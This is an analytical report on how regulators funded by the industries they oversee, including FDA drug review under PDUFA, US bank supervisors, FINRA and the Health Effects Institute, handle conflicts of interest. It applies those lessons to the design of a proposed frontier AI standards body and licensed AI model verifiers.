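In 2002 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The Chamber of Commerce calls the improvement since 1992 a direct result of PDUFA. Comparing approval times before and after the law is not enough to establish this, because computers, management and the drugs also changed.

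In *Approval Times for New Drugs*, Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) examined whether the source of the FDA's funding affected how quickly it reviewed drugs. They concluded that reviews became faster mainly because the FDA had more staff, regardless of who paid for them. If that is right, Congress could have sped up reviews just as much with tax money. Industry money made the difference because Congress had not provided enough.

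### Did faster reviews let through more dangerous drugs?

The GAO also counted how many drugs were later withdrawn from the market for safety reasons. Six of the 193 drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 were withdrawn (3.10 per cent), compared with nine of the 259 approved from 1993 to 2000 (3.47 per cent). One fewer withdrawal in the later period would have made the two rates nearly equal.

Within the later period, the withdrawal rate rose from 1.56 per cent for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 (two of 128) to 5.34 per cent for those approved from 1997 to 2000 (seven of 131). The 1997 renewal had begun to shorten the standard deadline from twelve months to ten, so this rise would be expected if deadlines caused mistakes. But with so few withdrawals, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in six. On the other hand, the newer drugs had been on sale for less time,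 so some of their faults had yet to emerge. The painkiller Vioxx, for example, was approved in 1999 and stayed on the market until 2004.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined the effect of deadlines more directly in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They found that once PDUFA took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadline. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

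These estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2 per cent of other drugs were withdrawn (an invented figure), the central estimate would imply a withdrawal rate of about 10 per cent for drugs approved just before the deadline, with an interval of 2.6 to 36 per cent.

FDA staff challenged the study in a letter to the journal. They had found errors in the data, and their own analysis showed no significant increase in safety problems. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the errors, repeated the analysis and stood by their main conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again linked approvals just before the deadline with more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may have been because the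 deadlines cut short discussion late in the review.

The pattern could also arise because difficult reviews take longer. Reviewers may approve a straightforward drug early but need until the deadline for one with worrying side effects. Drugs approved just before the deadline would then be riskier, but not because of the deadline. Comparing them with drugs approved just after it helps test this explanation, because those were probably hard cases too. If the later approvals turned out safer, the extra time is a more plausible explanation than the difficulty of the review.

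In *The Risk We Bear*, Olson (2008) compared reports of adverse reactions to drugs approved before and after PDUFA and found that faster reviews were associated with more reports of serious reactions, after adjusting for differences between the drugs. These reports include many harms that don't lead to a drug's withdrawal, which is rare. But they depend on doctors, patients and companies choosing to report, which they may do more often for a drug that is new or in the news. Because the FDA deliberately speeds up its work on drugs for serious illnesses, some of the extra reactions may also reflect how sick the patients were, despite the adjustments.

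Faster review can still benefit patients overall if it leads to more adverse reactions, because they also get useful drugs sooner. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that PDUFA's faster approvals brought benefits worth $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. To measure the harm, they looked at drugs submitted under the first two PDUFA agreements and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and estimated that these led to the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years.

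The estimate of gains depends on valuing a year of life at $100,000, and $7 billion to $11 billion of the total is extra profit for drug companies. Consumers gained $7 billion to $20 billion, equivalent to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. That is still more than the loss, though the margin is much smaller at the low end. The estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with serious side effects, which Olson's data could capture. But it favors PDUFA's critics by counting all the harm from the withdrawn drugs, including harm that a slower review would not have prevented.

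### Money, deadlines and negotiation

PDUFA simultaneously made companies pay for reviews, gave reviewers deadlines, and gave the industry a formal role in setting those deadlines. Any of these changes could have made reviews less careful, and each would call for a different remedy.

The studies provide the least evidence about the effect of the funding source. The GAO compared drugs approved before and after all three changes, so its figures cannot separate their effects. Philipson and colleagues estimated the value of the changes as a package. To isolate the effect of fees, a researcher would need to compare a fee-funded regulator with a tax-funded one that had the same staff, deadlines and procedures. The 2003 study came closest, but it measured the length of reviews, not their quality.

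The evidence about deadlines is better. The 2008 deadline study compared drugs approved by the same agency under the same fee system, some just before a deadline and some at other times. Industry funding can't easily explain a difference between the two groups, because companies paid fees in both cases. Olson's results also suggest that faster reviews carry a risk, but extra staff can speed up reviews just as deadlines can. If deadlines are the problem, replacing the fees with taxes would not solve it if Congress kept the deadlines.

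None of these studies tests the effect of negotiation, because every PDUFA agreement has involved the industry. Companies negotiated deadlines that may have done harm, but Congress could have imposed deadlines on its own, as it did in 1962. That year's law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, a limit the agency routinely missed. The PDUFA deadlines probably worked better because they came with money for staff and because the FDA had to defend its record every five years to people whose fees it needed. If so, the industry's place in the negotiations is so valuable to it because the program must be renewed periodically.

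An AI evaluation fund can separate industry funding from negotiated targets more easily than the FDA could. It can charge developers fees without letting them negotiate its targets, which is how the FDA already treats tobacco companies. It would still need a deadline, since developers can't reasonably wait indefinitely for an evaluation. The evaluator could have the right to extend the deadline without the developer's consent if it finds something serious in the last few days. The new FDA agreement allows something similar, but only for manufacturing problems, and mainly to give a company another chance of approval.

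### Other countries' drug regulators

Several drug regulators depend on industry fees more heavily than the FDA does. Demasi (2022), in *From FDA to MHRA*, an investigation for The BMJ, compared the share of their budgets that came from industry:

| Regulator | Share from industry |
|---|---|
| Australia | 96% |
| European Union | 89% |
| United Kingdom | 86% |
| Japan | 85% |
| United States | 65% |
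| Canada | 50.5% |

The shares are not perfectly comparable, because regulators do different work and count it differently. According to the FDA's own accounts, fees funded 76 per cent of drug review in 2022. This is well above the 65 per cent in the table, which probably covers a wider range of activities.

The FDA got a smaller share of its income from industry than the European Medicines Agency did, yet it reviewed drugs faster, which is one thing companies want. For drugs approved between 2011 and 2015, Downing, Zhang and Ross (2017) found a median review time of 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the European agency. Europe's procedures differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that fees have no effect, but it is a reason not to use the share of income from companies to rank regulators by how much they serve the industry.

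The share of a regulator's income that comes from fees also doesn't measure how much power the payers have. If a regulator got all its income from a charge that parliament had set permanently, companies would have no occasion to bargain with it. A regulator that got only a third of its income from fees, but had to renegotiate them with companies every year, might find it much harder to displease those companies.

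By Carpenter and Moss's standard, proof of capture also requires evidence that the industry deliberately moved the regulator away from the public interest. The PDUFA minutes show companies pressing for limits on staff and fees, which is evidence of intent to influence the agency. Harm to the public is less clear, because patients also wanted faster reviews and, if Philipson and colleagues are even roughly right, benefited from them overall.

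## Bank supervisors, brokers and the planned AI standards body

A US bank can change its supervisor by changing its charter, the licence under which it operates, whereas a drug company that dislikes an FDA decision cannot take its application to another American regulator. If the bank's supervisor is funded by fees, it loses income when the bank leaves. AI developers would have a similar choice if a government licensed several independent verification organisations (IVOs) and let each developer hire one.

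### How a bank chooses its supervisor

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, supervises nationally chartered banks. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

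State and national charters once gave banks quite different powers and duties. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) explains that many of these differences have disappeared, and that many commentators now think banks choose a charter based on cost and how accessible the supervisor seems. Small banks tend to prefer state charters, which have simpler applications and lower supervisory fees. Larger banks, especially those that want branches in several states, tend to prefer national charters. Some very large banks have switched charters. JPMorgan Chase moved its lead bank from a national charter to a state one and back between 1996 and 2010.

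Defenders of the system say that a bank can escape a heavy-handed supervisor and that competition between supervisors removes unnecessary rules. Critics fear that supervisors will compete by being lax, as Federal Reserve chairman Arthur Burns warned in 1974.

Comparing banks under different supervisors doesn't settle the argument. If banks under one supervisor take more risks, the supervisor may be lenient, or banks that already planned to take risks may have chosen that supervisor.

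### Two examiners at the same bank

Agarwal and colleagues got around this problem by comparing state and federal examiners at the same banks. The Riegle Act of 1994 led them to take turns at many state-chartered banks, to spare the banks two examinations in one year. The examiners alternate every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. Because the visits follow a schedule, neither kind of examiner should systematically arrive when a bank is in worse health. If one kind still gives worse ratings, the difference probably lies with the examiners.

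Both use the CAMELS scale, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A bad rating can raise what a bank pays for deposit insurance and count against it when it wants to merge or open branches.

From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners undid some of this by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in management ratings, where examiners have the most discretion. Under federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, which suggests that the examiners made them admit and correct problems. Some banks began tidying their accounts before federal visits, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

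Agarwal and colleagues also looked at what happened to the banks, because a tougher examiner isn't necessarily a better one. In states whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones, more banks failed and more could not repay the government money they had received in the financial crisis. A weak local economy could explain both the leniency and the failures. But the gap between state and federal examiners at an individual bank also predicted whether that bank would later get into severe trouble, which is harder to explain by the local economy.

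Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the two examiners usefully divide the work, with a quick state check followed by a thorough federal one, because state examiners would then have no reason to reverse federal downgrades. State examiners also became more lenient relative to federal ones when the local economy was doing badly, which is when a thorough examination matters most.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that the most important reason for state leniency was concern for the local economy, especially unemployment. State departments were also softer when they lacked money and skilled staff. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including examiners going easy on banks that might later hire them. In an earlier version of the paper (2012), however, they wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states.

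This suggests that an AI evaluator can be lenient without anyone corrupting it. A government institute may worry about jobs at a local developer, and a poorly funded evaluator may miss faults or lack the staff to defend a harsh report.

The results call for caution because only banks rated 1 or 2 took part in the rotation, and most were small. In 1996 the average bank that alternated between its state regulator and the FDIC had assets of $95 million. State regulators also complained of bias, because two of the four economists worked in the Federal Reserve System when the research first appeared. The published abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators* is worded slightly more cautiously than the 2013 one, stating that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

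The study also does not isolate the effect of fees, because state and federal supervisors differ in their staff, budgets and loyalties as well as their funding. A better test would compare banks that pay different fees for reasons unrelated to their risk. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) more directly addresses the link between banking regulators' funding and their incentives. Agarwal and colleagues do report that banks' decisions to enter a state or move there were related to how lenient its examiners were, as one would expect if banks shop for supervisors.

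### Washington Mutual's supervisor

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was the federal supervisor of thrifts, banks that specialise in home loans. The largest thrift it supervised was Washington Mutual, which had $300 billion in assets. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* puts the fees Washington Mutual paid the OTS at $30 million or more a year, or 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. That implies total revenue of roughly $200 million to $250 million a year.

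Between 2004 and 2008 the OTS found more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, but it took no enforcement action until 2008 (Levin, 2010, *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*). Examiners reported poor lending practices every year, and the bank promised to improve. In 2004, for example, they found that the bank paid its loan officers for volume and speed but not for loan quality. The OTS closed the matter when the bank promised to redesign the pay system. A year later the bank had changed nothing, and the OTS asked again.

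The bank's own risk managers said this patience surprised them. One testified that the OTS was much more light-handed than other regulators he had dealt with. John Reich, the director of the OTS, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent" in a 2007 email about a lunch with him.

The FDIC was the backup supervisor, and it had much more to lose. Its insurance fund held about $45 billion, and the collapse of a $300 billion bank might have used it up. But from 2006 the OTS kept the FDIC out of examinations of banks with good ratings, including Washington Mutual. The OTS denied an FDIC examiner access to the bank's data, would not let him review loan files and refused him a desk at the bank for months. In September 2008 the FDIC downgraded the bank on its own authority, and the OTS followed the same day. Regulators closed the bank a week later.

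Levin suggested that the fees may have contributed to the agency's reluctance to act. The OTS also seems to have believed that a profitable bank could carry on as it was. Its lead examiner wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" while the bank was not losing much money. A supervisor funded by taxes might have made the same mistake while house prices were rising. The bank did try to influence policy, since the OTS used Washington Mutual's data to argue against stricter guidance on risky mortgages. That comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than the fees alone do, though it doesn't show that the fees changed the agency's decisions.

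Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2011 and moved its powers to other federal supervisors. The thrifts it had overseen then faced stricter supervision, and on average they increased their small-business lending by about 10 per cent. This suggests that the OTS had been lenient by choice, and that stricter supervision did not simply reduce lending.

The FDIC's experience is a reason to give a second AI evaluator its own legal right of access. If the second evaluator needs permission from the developer or the first evaluator, it is likely to be shut out when the two evaluators disagree. It also helps if the second evaluator loses something when the first is wrong, as the FDIC did. An insurer that had to pay for harm a model caused would have a similar incentive.

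### How FINRA oversees brokers

A bank can choose between several supervisors, but US brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that it writes and enforces rules for the member firms that fund it through their fees. The SEC supervises it.

Because membership is compulsory, a broker can't take its fees to a more lenient regulator. Brokers can still lobby together, as the payers of Britain's gambling levy can. One safeguard is that governors who represent the public must outnumber those from the industry, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

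The safeguard depends on who counts as a member of the public. Critics of FINRA worry about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest. For example, a governor who has never worked for a broker could still sit on the board of a bank that owns one. An AI body could prevent some of this by barring public members from holding shares in developers and by checking for conflicts every year instead of only on appointment.

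SEC supervision is the other safeguard. If FINRA were too lenient with its members, the SEC could step in without persuading the brokers on FINRA's board. This would help only if the SEC noticed the leniency and was willing to be strict itself. The safeguards show that an industry can pay for its overseer without having the final say, but not how well FINRA polices brokers.

### Hassabis's proposal

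On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a frontier AI standards body modeled on FINRA. Developers would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Submission would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to go through it before releasing a model in the United States. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

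Hassabis expected most of the body's money to come from industry. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the body would need a lot of money to hire first-rate specialists and pay for the computing power that large tests require. The Council on Foreign Relations sees talent as the scarcest resource and notes that expertise has increasingly moved to private companies. An industry-funded body could probably come closer than a government agency to matching developers' salaries.

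The Council's experts think a FINRA-style body could work, but they compare developers' funding of their own evaluators to the way credit-rating agencies were paid before the 2008 crisis. They want to separate three jobs, each with its own finances: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building testing equipment, and running evaluations. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the definitions, while developers could pay for shared testing equipment.

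This division makes sense because whoever defines a pass can make the tests easy without changing any results. Writing definitions should also cost much less than running large tests, so outside money could plausibly cover it. But neutral money is hard to find, since charities' donors and governments can both have a stake in AI companies' success.

The voluntary first stage has another weakness. A developer whose model would fail has the most reason to stay out, and one that has joined can threaten to leave. If the body needs a good early record to persuade Congress to make testing compulsory, it also has a reason to keep its members happy while it builds that record. Legislators could reduce this pressure by setting in advance a date for membership to become compulsory.

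### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The plan later stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

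The three companies began their discussions before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by 24 September the three companies were planning to set up the body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a self-regulator that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting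 safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors. The companies had not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

Much else was undecided in September, including whether the Authority should test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that already does some testing. The working group was still discussing this, and some members thought the center lacked the resources to do all the testing that frontier models will need.

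Hassabis's proposal suggests that developers would fund the Authority, but the reported plan includes no budget and no way of dividing the cost. These gaps matter because the Authority would start with so few members. If the three founders each paid a third, any one of them could remove a third of the Authority's income by leaving, more than twice the share of the OTS's income that came from Washington Mutual. A founder might be reluctant to leave after a harsh finding because that would look bad, but a private threat to leave could still work before the Authority published anything.

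The working group's list of possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Its list of possible scientific advisers included METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes. The group had not yet approached everyone it was considering. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it would be awkward for METR if Barnes took a paid post at a body those companies fund, and more awkward if the Authority certified auditors and METR applied for certification.

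### Arguments for and against the Authority

The best argument for the Authority is speed. The federal plan has stalled, while a private body needs only its members' agreement to begin. The companies also know their own models better than any legislator, and can pay for experts whom a public agency might struggle to hire. Common rules for reporting incidents would be useful even if the Authority did nothing else, because they would make developers easier to compare.

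Several objections concern who is in charge. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI.

Others fear that the Authority could keep competitors out, especially those that publish their models for anyone to use. 李 reports that Meta and many such developers would probably not face the first round of evaluations, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. They might then have to meet rules that three competitors had already written. If those rules required months of expensive testing, Google could absorb the cost much more easily than a start-up, which is the danger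 that Stigler emphasised.

Such a rule could be written in good faith, since companies naturally write standards around the tests they already run, which suit companies of their size. Setting fees in proportion to revenue would make it easier for smaller developers to pay for the Authority, but would not reduce their cost of meeting its standards. For that, they would need votes on the standards or help with the tests.

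Certifying auditors may turn out to be the Authority's most important power. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are three of the six companies that promised the White House they would hire external auditors. If customers and officials came to expect auditors to be certified by the Authority, these three would help decide who could audit all six. An auditor that had offended one founder might find it harder to work for the others.

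The Authority is modeled on FINRA, but would begin without the features that do most to limit the payers' influence. No government agency supervises it as the SEC supervises FINRA, developers do not have to join, and its founders have not promised a public majority on its board. The founders could add a public majority without waiting for Congress, and could commit to several years of payments so that leaving would not save them money. Supervision and compulsory membership would require government action.

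### Developers choosing among licensed verifiers

Under California's SB 813, by contrast, the state would decide who could be a verifier, but developers could still choose among those it certified.

The banking evidence suggests that a developer could end up with a lenient verifier without looking for one. State bank examiners were more lenient when their departments lacked money and skilled staff, and state charters attracted small banks partly because they were cheaper. A developer that chooses the cheapest verifier may also get the one with the fewest specialists and the least time to find faults. The state could set a minimum amount of testing for each model, or fix the price so that verifiers compete on quality.

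Verifiers would probably depend on individual clients more than the OTS did. If the six companies in the White House agreement each paid the same amount, and three verifiers had two clients each, every developer would provide half of its verifier's income. That is more than three times Washington Mutual's share of the OTS budget. If an honest report led one client to leave, the verifier could lose half its staff.

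Limiting the share of a verifier's income that can come from one client would not work well because there are too few developers. A verifier would need at least seven clients to keep each at or below 15 per cent of its income, and the group has only six developers. Verifiers could add smaller developers or sell other services, but selling other services would create new conflicts of interest.

A licensing agency could instead make it much harder for a developer to leave a strict verifier. It could require the developer to keep its verifier for three years or explain to the agency why it wanted a change. It could also give the old verifier the right to publish its last report and pass its unresolved findings to the new one. These rules would not stop a developer from choosing a lenient verifier at the start.

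Alternating verifiers, as the bank supervisors do, would also weaken each developer's hold over its verifiers. But it would be much less useful for identifying lenient verifiers than it is in banking, because there are thousands of banks to compare and only a handful of frontier AI developers. Suppose a strict verifier finds a serious fault in 20 per cent of models and a lenient one in 10 per cent. An agency would need about 200 evaluations from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard. If six developers each released four models a year, those 400 evaluations would take nearly 17 years.

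Having two verifiers test the same model at the same time would be faster. If only one finds a fault, the agency can have somebody repeat the test to see who was right. Paying two verifiers would cost roughly twice as much, so the agency might do it for only some models, without telling the verifiers which ones in advance.

Governments can also compete to attract business. If several US states licensed verifiers, a developer might choose the state with the easiest requirements, much as a bank can choose its charter. A state that charged verifiers for their licences, or hoped to attract AI companies, would have a reason to be lenient. The bank examiners' concern about local unemployment suggests that a state might be lenient even if nobody offered it anything. A federal minimum standard would limit how far states could lower their requirements, but the different ratings from state and federal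 bank examiners show that two agencies can apply the same rule very differently.

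## Boards that separate payers from researchers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing the Standards Authority that would oversee them, and would probably also pay for it. Some research bodies put a board between the companies that pay and the people who do the research. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American non-profit, has done this since 1980. It studies the health effects of air pollution with funding from vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

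### How the Health Effects Institute works

In the 1970s, vehicle makers and the EPA disagreed about the science behind limits on exhaust fumes. They supported the creation of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to produce research that both sides would accept. *Testimony of Daniel S. Greenbaum* (2012), given to Congress by HEI's president, explains that the EPA's head and the industry must both agree to each board member, and that nobody who currently works for a sponsor may serve.

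Either side can therefore keep out a candidate who seems to favour the other, but it can also keep out one who is merely outspoken. The ban on sponsors' employees doesn't exclude every tie to motoring, since one member listed on HEI's *Board of Directors* page chairs the board of the Auto Club Group, a motorists' organisation.

HEI chooses its subjects through a five-year plan. According to its *Draft Strategic Plan 2025–2030*, it spent more than a year consulting sponsors, other officials and industry representatives, community members and researchers. A Research Committee then turns the priorities into roughly one call for proposals a year, each leading to four to eight studies, according to the grants database HigherGov. Outside scientists assess the applications, the committee chooses among them, and the board checks the whole selection process before giving final approval.

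Sponsors have the most influence at the start, when they can argue that a subject should not be a priority. The EPA and the vehicle makers often want different things, which makes it harder for either to keep an awkward subject off the list, but a subject that embarrassed both could still go unstudied.

A separate Review Committee examines the finished work. Its members had no part in the study, so they have no earlier decision to defend. According to Greenbaum, they meet in person to discuss each report, at least two biostatisticians take part, and HEI's contracts give it access to the underlying data. Researchers must report all their results, including those that show no effect. The committee then writes a commentary, which HEI publishes with the study.

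This second look costs little. The Health Effects Institute spent $4.8 million on research studies in the year to June 2025 and $0.4 million on reviewing them, or about 8 cents per dollar of research (*HEI Annual Report 2025*, 2025). Hiring two AI evaluators to test the same model would cost far more. Reviewers can find mistakes in the analysis by reading an evaluator's report and data, but a second evaluator might also find a fault that the first one never looked for.

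Neither committee can include anyone who works for a sponsor or has shown "a lack of objectivity" in their field, but past industry funding is allowed. Greenbaum warned against disqualifying scientists simply because industry or the EPA had once funded them, since some of the best experts have had several kinds of sponsor. An AI fund would also have to decide whether to accept experts with past industry funding, and it would have far fewer experts to choose from.

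*Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that EPA and industry officials considered HEI's work credible and objective. Only 4 of HEI's 49 projects were complete, however, so the officials had few results to judge. The EPA rated at least 44 per cent of the research as highly relevant to current policy, and the GAO suggested more open discussion between the EPA and HEI so that they could agree on more relevant projects. Keeping sponsors at a distance can make research less useful to them, so an AI fund would need some way of learning what regulators want to know.

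### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known test came from a study it had not funded. Harvard researchers had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, and linked the difference to fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. A larger study using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults found a 17 per cent difference between its most and least polluted cities. In 1997 the EPA used both studies to support its first limits on fine particles.

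Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012) describes how manufacturers, power companies, steelmakers and car makers spent heavily to discredit the science. An industry-backed group sent protesters in white lab coats to Capitol Hill, carrying signs, to demand that Harvard release its data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality. As a compromise, Harvard and the American Cancer Society agreed to let HEI organise an independent reanalysis.

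The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) sets out who did what:

- HEI's board appointed a panel of experts to oversee the project.
- The panel held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.
- An advisory board of scientists and interested parties suggested questions in the early stages.
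- A special panel of the Review Committee examined the results.

Critics of the studies could therefore influence the questions without choosing the analysts or approving their conclusions.

Krewski's team first audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It found a few errors, but none materially changed the results. The team calculated a 28 per cent higher death rate from the Six Cities data, compared with 26 per cent in the original study, and an 18 per cent higher rate from the Cancer Society data, compared with 17 per cent originally.

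Some of the other statistical models the team tried weakened the link between fine particles and deaths. In the Six Cities data, the link was substantially weaker, though still statistically significant, when the team allowed for the general fall in pollution during the study. In the Cancer Society data, it weakened when the team included sulphur dioxide or took account of similarities between neighbouring cities. Krewski's team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the extra deaths. The reviewers agreed, and added that no single study of this kind could establish cause. HEI confirmed the original figures and the basic association, but did not establish that fine particles alone explained it.

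Vehicle makers provided about half of HEI's money at the time, so this is good evidence that they did not control HEI. It is weaker evidence that the board's design was the reason. HEI's other main sponsor, the EPA, had based a major regulation on these findings, so either result would have disappointed one of the sponsors. An AI evaluation fund financed only by developers would have no second sponsor with the opposite interest.

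One case also cannot prove much. Suppose an independent body would confirm a sound study nine times in ten, and a captured body would do so five times in ten (invented figures). If the body was equally likely to be independent or captured at the outset, one confirmation would raise the probability that it is independent from 50 to 64 per cent.

John Graham, a risk analyst who had taught at Harvard, welcomed the decision to involve HEI but still wanted the data to be public. HEI didn't publish its reanalysis until 2000, too late to inform the EPA's 1997 decision. An AI developer might replace a model several times during a wait that long.

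### The public share since 2025

HEI's two main sponsors no longer pay similar amounts for its core work. EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* lists an award of $25 million over the five years to March 2025. HigherGov lists the next award as $15 million over five years from September 2025. The annual amount falls from $5 million to $3 million, and the listed dates leave a five-month gap between the awards.

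HEI's accounts already show the change:

| Year to June | EPA grants for core research | Industry contributions | EPA share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4.30m | $5.27m | 45% |
| 2025 | $2.22m | $5.25m | 30% |

If industry contributions stay the same and HEI receives the new award in equal instalments, the EPA's share will be about 36 per cent. The EPA has increased its spending on HEI's separate energy programme from $2.4 million to $5.1 million, but that money pays mainly for studies of oil and gas production. HEI's net assets fell from $8.4 million to $5.9 million over the year.

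Companies now provide a larger share of the Health Effects Institute's (HEI) funding, although they didn't pay more and no rule changed. They still need the EPA's agreement on board members, but if they stopped paying, HEI would now lose a much larger part of its core income. No single company has much of this power, because HEI lists 19 vehicle and engine makers among its research sponsors and the average one provides about 5 per cent of their combined payments.

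Government money also protects researchers only if the government's goals differ from the industry's. HigherGov lists clean air among the new award's goals, but also American energy dominance and bringing back American car industry jobs. These look like general agency goals and are not evidence of interference in HEI's research.

### Italy's charge on drug promotion

A 2003 Italian law makes drug companies pay 5 per cent of what they spend on promoting medicines to doctors, excluding the cost of sales staff. The companies that do most to shape doctors' opinions therefore contribute most towards independent evidence. One weakness of the levy is that companies declare their own spending, and another is that they can reduce the bill by employing more sales representatives and sponsoring fewer conferences.

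The Italian Medicines Agency collects the levy. Half helps patients get drugs for rare and serious diseases, and the rest supports independent research, safety monitoring and information about medicines. The agency chooses the research topics, and companies can't apply for the grants. Its first call for proposals, in 2005, covered rare diseases, direct comparisons between treatments, and how drugs perform in ordinary use. Outside experts helped choose the projects.

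The fund can pay for studies that companies have little reason to run. A drug manufacturer is unlikely to test whether patients do just as well on half the dose, because the result could halve its sales. AI developers likewise have little reason to pay for a study of whether a cheaper rival model is safer.

However, a compulsory charge does not ensure that research takes place. The agency must also issue a call for proposals, choose projects and sign contracts, and it has not issued a call every year. A law creating an AI fund could prevent such gaps by requiring the administrator to open a call by a fixed date each year and explain any unspent money.

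### A fee for each insured American

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) is a non-profit that the US Congress created in 2010 to compare medical treatments. Health insurers, and employers that insure their own workers, help fund it through a yearly fee for each person they cover. The fee began at $1, rose to $2, and now increases with national health spending. PCORI also receives tax money, and in 2019 Congress extended its funding for ten years.

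The head of the GAO appoints most of PCORI's board. The law reserves seats for patients, doctors and other health workers, insurers and employers, and three seats for makers of drugs, medical devices and diagnostic tests. The board sets research priorities after inviting public comment, and PCORI must have its research peer reviewed.

Manufacturers thus help choose studies that may compare their products with rivals', although they don't pay the fee. Three of them can't outvote the rest of a board with more than 20 members, but they can warn the others, sometimes correctly, that a study is impractical or unfair. They also learn early which comparisons the board is considering. Insurers pay the fee and also have seats, and they gain when a study finds that a cheap treatment works as well as an expensive one.

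Congress also limited how the results could be used. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, may not refuse to cover a treatment solely because of PCORI's research. PCORI may not use a fixed cost per year of healthy life to decide which treatments are worthwhile, and its published findings may not include recommendations on what insurers should cover.

These limits leave researchers free to report that a treatment works badly, but they reduce how much that finding can cost the manufacturer. A law on AI evaluation could have the same effect if it gave evaluators generous funding and complete freedom to publish but barred regulators from delaying a model because of the evaluators' findings. HEI takes no policy positions either, but the EPA can use HEI's research to write rules, as it did with the Six Cities study.

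### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for an Oversight Board that hears appeals against its decisions to remove or keep users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a trust separates the board from the company. Meta first put in $130 million for six years, or nearly $22 million a year, and it can't take the money back. The trust's own legal entity, not Meta, employs the board's members under contract. A separate group of trustees, who serve fixed terms, must agree before anyone can end a member's contract.

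Meta therefore can't respond to an unwelcome decision by dismissing the person who made it or cancelling that year's budget. But the Oversight Board depends entirely on Meta for new money. Kalkar and colleagues report that the company adds funds periodically, and conclude that this kind of trust relies on the payer's goodwill.

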